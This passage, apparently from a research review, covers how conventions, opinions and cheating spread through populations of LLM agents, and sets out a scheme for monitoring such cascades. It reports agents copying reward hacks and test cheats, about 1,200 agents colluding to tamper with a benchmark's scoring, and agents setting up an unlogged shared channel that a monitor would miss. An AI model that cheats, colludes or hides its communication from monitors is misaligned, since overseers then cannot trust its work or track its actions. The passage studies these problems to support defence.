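This is good evidence that measured responses can produce a jump, but it is a limited test of whether real deployments behave this way. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers that the researchers had measured, so the theory was unlikely to leave out anything important. Baumann and Starnini also used only one model and one prompt.

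None of the studies of AI agents described here applies k-core pruning or measures clusters of marginal agents. Baumann and Starnini use equations that include bootstrap percolation as a special case, but present them as a theory of threshold cascades.

### Conventions and opinions can flip back

Studies of critical mass measure how many committed agents it takes to overturn an established convention. Committed agents never change, so they are seeds, but the other agents can switch back. In Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, randomly paired agents gained points for choosing the same name and remembered only their last few interactions. Populations of 24 agents settled on a shared name without being told to agree as a group. The committed share needed to replace that name ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model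 and which name was already in use. In one case, the population abandoned its name without any committed agents.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry within a single model. A committed minority of 3% could move the population from one convention to another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. A single figure for critical mass therefore applies only to a particular change in a particular population and doesn't measure that population's general stability.

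The position of the committed agents also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents using decision rules extracted from four language models. On a network with a heavy-tailed degree distribution, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents were hubs, 16% when they were chosen at random, and 35% when they had few links.

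Passaro and colleagues also tested whether agreement depends on lasting links. With one pair of words, a fully connected population never reached agreement, but agents with four fixed contacts each always did. When the researchers reshuffled the links before every interaction, the agents never agreed. Each agent still had four contacts, so the average number of links alone would not reveal this difference.

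Opinions can jump even though agents are free to change back. In De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, one agent at a time saw the opinions of all the others and chose between two positions. Let m be the share holding the first position minus the share holding the second. Across nine models and 100 pairs of positions, the probability of choosing the first was close to

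$$P(m)=\tfrac12\bigl[1+\tanh\bigl(\beta(m+h)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where β measures the pull of the majority and h the agent's own bias. At β = 2, a population can remain stuck in the position its agents disfavour as long as h is below 0.27. An agent with that bias would choose its preferred position about 74% of the time if the group were evenly split.

De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. On one question, the group changed its opinion and kept the new one after they were removed, but on another it went back to its original opinion even when the researchers had added 225. When they varied the number gradually, the group's opinion switched abruptly at a critical share of stubborn agents, and this share was different when agents were being added than when they were being removed. As in bootstrap percolation, the jump occurs where a stable and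 an unstable solution merge, so it can happen even when agents can flip back, but the threshold then has to come from equations that allow this.

*Physics of Agents* (2026) uses a related model from magnetism, in which agents revise their opinions to reduce social pressure from their contacts. After being fitted on random networks, the model could predict behaviour on other types of network. Models of this kind are strong alternatives to one-way threshold models when agents can revise their opinions.

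How long a flip lasts depends largely on where the new behaviour is stored. A published post stays published, so permanent activation is a reasonable assumption for sharing. In Vaid's experiments, agents given a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time if they had first seen an accepted cheat and 32% if they had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes ideas that agents write into files, where the ideas can remain after an agent's context is reset.

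### What monitoring would have to measure

The following scheme is meant to estimate how close a population of agents is to a jump in one particular behaviour. It is an inference from the theory and these experiments, and none of the experiments tests it.

The monitor first measures a response curve by running isolated copies of an agent through the same task, varying how many contacts the agent has and how many of them show the behaviour. Each combination needs enough trials to estimate a probability. Trials with no active contacts are also needed to measure how often agents flip unprompted. Baumann and Starnini used 200 queries per combination and about two million per post, because some of their agents had up to 155 contacts. If no agent reads more than six others, there are only 21 combinations with at least one active contact, which take 4,200 trials at 200 per combination.

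Estimates of the branching factor must be more precise near the threshold. With five onward contacts and a 20% chance of copying, 200 trials give a standard error of about 0.14. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 1,600 trials.

The monitor also needs a log of which agents read each other's output, with the direction of each link. If agent A reads agent B's code, B can influence A, but not necessarily the reverse. The log should include shared files, because two agents can influence each other through a file without exchanging messages. It should also record when each agent read something, since an old link may no longer matter.

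The curve and the log together give the expected number of marginal agents, which are those that one more active contact would flip. In the model of Baumann and Starnini, if one more contact becomes active, an inactive agent with m active contacts out of d flips with probability g(m + 1, d). Adding these probabilities over all inactive agents gives the expected number. Suppose 600 inactive agents have no active contacts, 300 have one and 100 have two, and one more active contact would flip them with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 40% respectively. The expected number of marginal agents is then 6 + 15 + 40 = 61, and 40 of these are among the 100 agents with two active contacts.

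To estimate the branching factor, the monitor can simulate small disturbances on the logged network. Each simulation flips one random inactive agent, uses the response curve to decide which of its readers follow, and repeats the step for each agent that flips. Over many simulations, the monitor can calculate the average number of flips caused by each flip after the first. An average that rises toward 1 as activity grows would be a warning. But in a population of a few hundred, the outcome can depend on chance over a wide range of seed numbers, as in the earlier example of 256 people. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) also finds that outcomes follow deterministic predictions only above a critical population size.

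A live test would be a check, but it requires introducing a behaviour into the real population. A harmless behaviour, such as an unusual way of formatting notes, may spread very differently from cheating. If a complete log of a large population is impractical, a monitor could use the random observers described in the previous section.

### Why the measurements could mislead

The most serious objection is that an agent may not have a single response curve. In the experiments of Banerjee and Moghaddas, agents needed 3 endorsements from experts to accept a plausible forecast, but 9.4 from unreliable peers. Agents that the prompt described as credulous accepted it after one endorsement, and those described as hardened never did. Small changes in context also affect cheating: in one of Vaid's experiments, telling agents in one line that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying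 from 96% to 68%. A monitor would therefore need separate curves for different behaviours and contexts, and might not have the right one when something new begins to spread. Testing many cases and using the plausible curve that predicts the most spread would be safer, but would cause more false alarms.

Replacing the model can invalidate a curve. Hu and colleagues found that, when given three references from the same source, Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks in 52% of submissions and Claude Opus 5 in 15%. An update could also move a population closer to the threshold without changing any link or visible behaviour. The monitor would have to repeat the trials before each update and whenever the mix of models changes. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) measures susceptibility separately in populations of one model and in mixed populations, because an agent may respond differently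 to copies of itself than to other models. Mixing models can also lower the branching factor if some rarely copy. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's trials with an accepted cheat.

When agents can abandon a claim after adopting it, a second curve is needed to describe how often they keep believing it. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured both adoption and retention. In their simulations, a population that had reached agreement kept it after the researchers withdrew the committed agents. A monitor that measured only adoption could estimate the risk of a flip, but not whether removing the cause would reverse it.

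Many agent systems also depend on a central hub rather than sparse links. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs with a shared library, to which the system automatically added every accepted proof. Agents looking for useful techniques found fraudulent ones there. If 100 agents read the same library and 40% copy from it, 40 can flip in one step, with no plateau first. The average branching factor could look low until the bad entry appears, because most agents directly influence few others. Checking what enters the library would be more useful than watching for a gradual build-up.

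Agents can also flip together without influencing one another. Vaid found that single agents with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 cases. If an operator added the sentence for a whole population, the sudden rise in cheating would look like a cascade, but cutting links would not prevent it. Trials with no active neighbours can reveal such effects if they use the same instructions and tasks as the real agents. If the behaviour spreads by contagion, agents in the population should flip only after they have read from an active contact, which can be checked in the log.

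Real incidents can be hard to separate in this way. Passaro and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents were unlikely to discover the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that read about the exploits may therefore have been unusually willing to use them, in which case the number of those agents that cheated would overstate the effect of reading.

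Private links are harder to correct for. Flint and colleagues cite a case in which agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a shared channel and developed conventions for using it within hours. A monitor that logs only the intended channels will underestimate the branching factor. For behaviour that spreads after a single exposure, this factor is roughly proportional to the number of links, so a log of a random 70% of them would give an estimate of 0.8 when the true value is 1.14.
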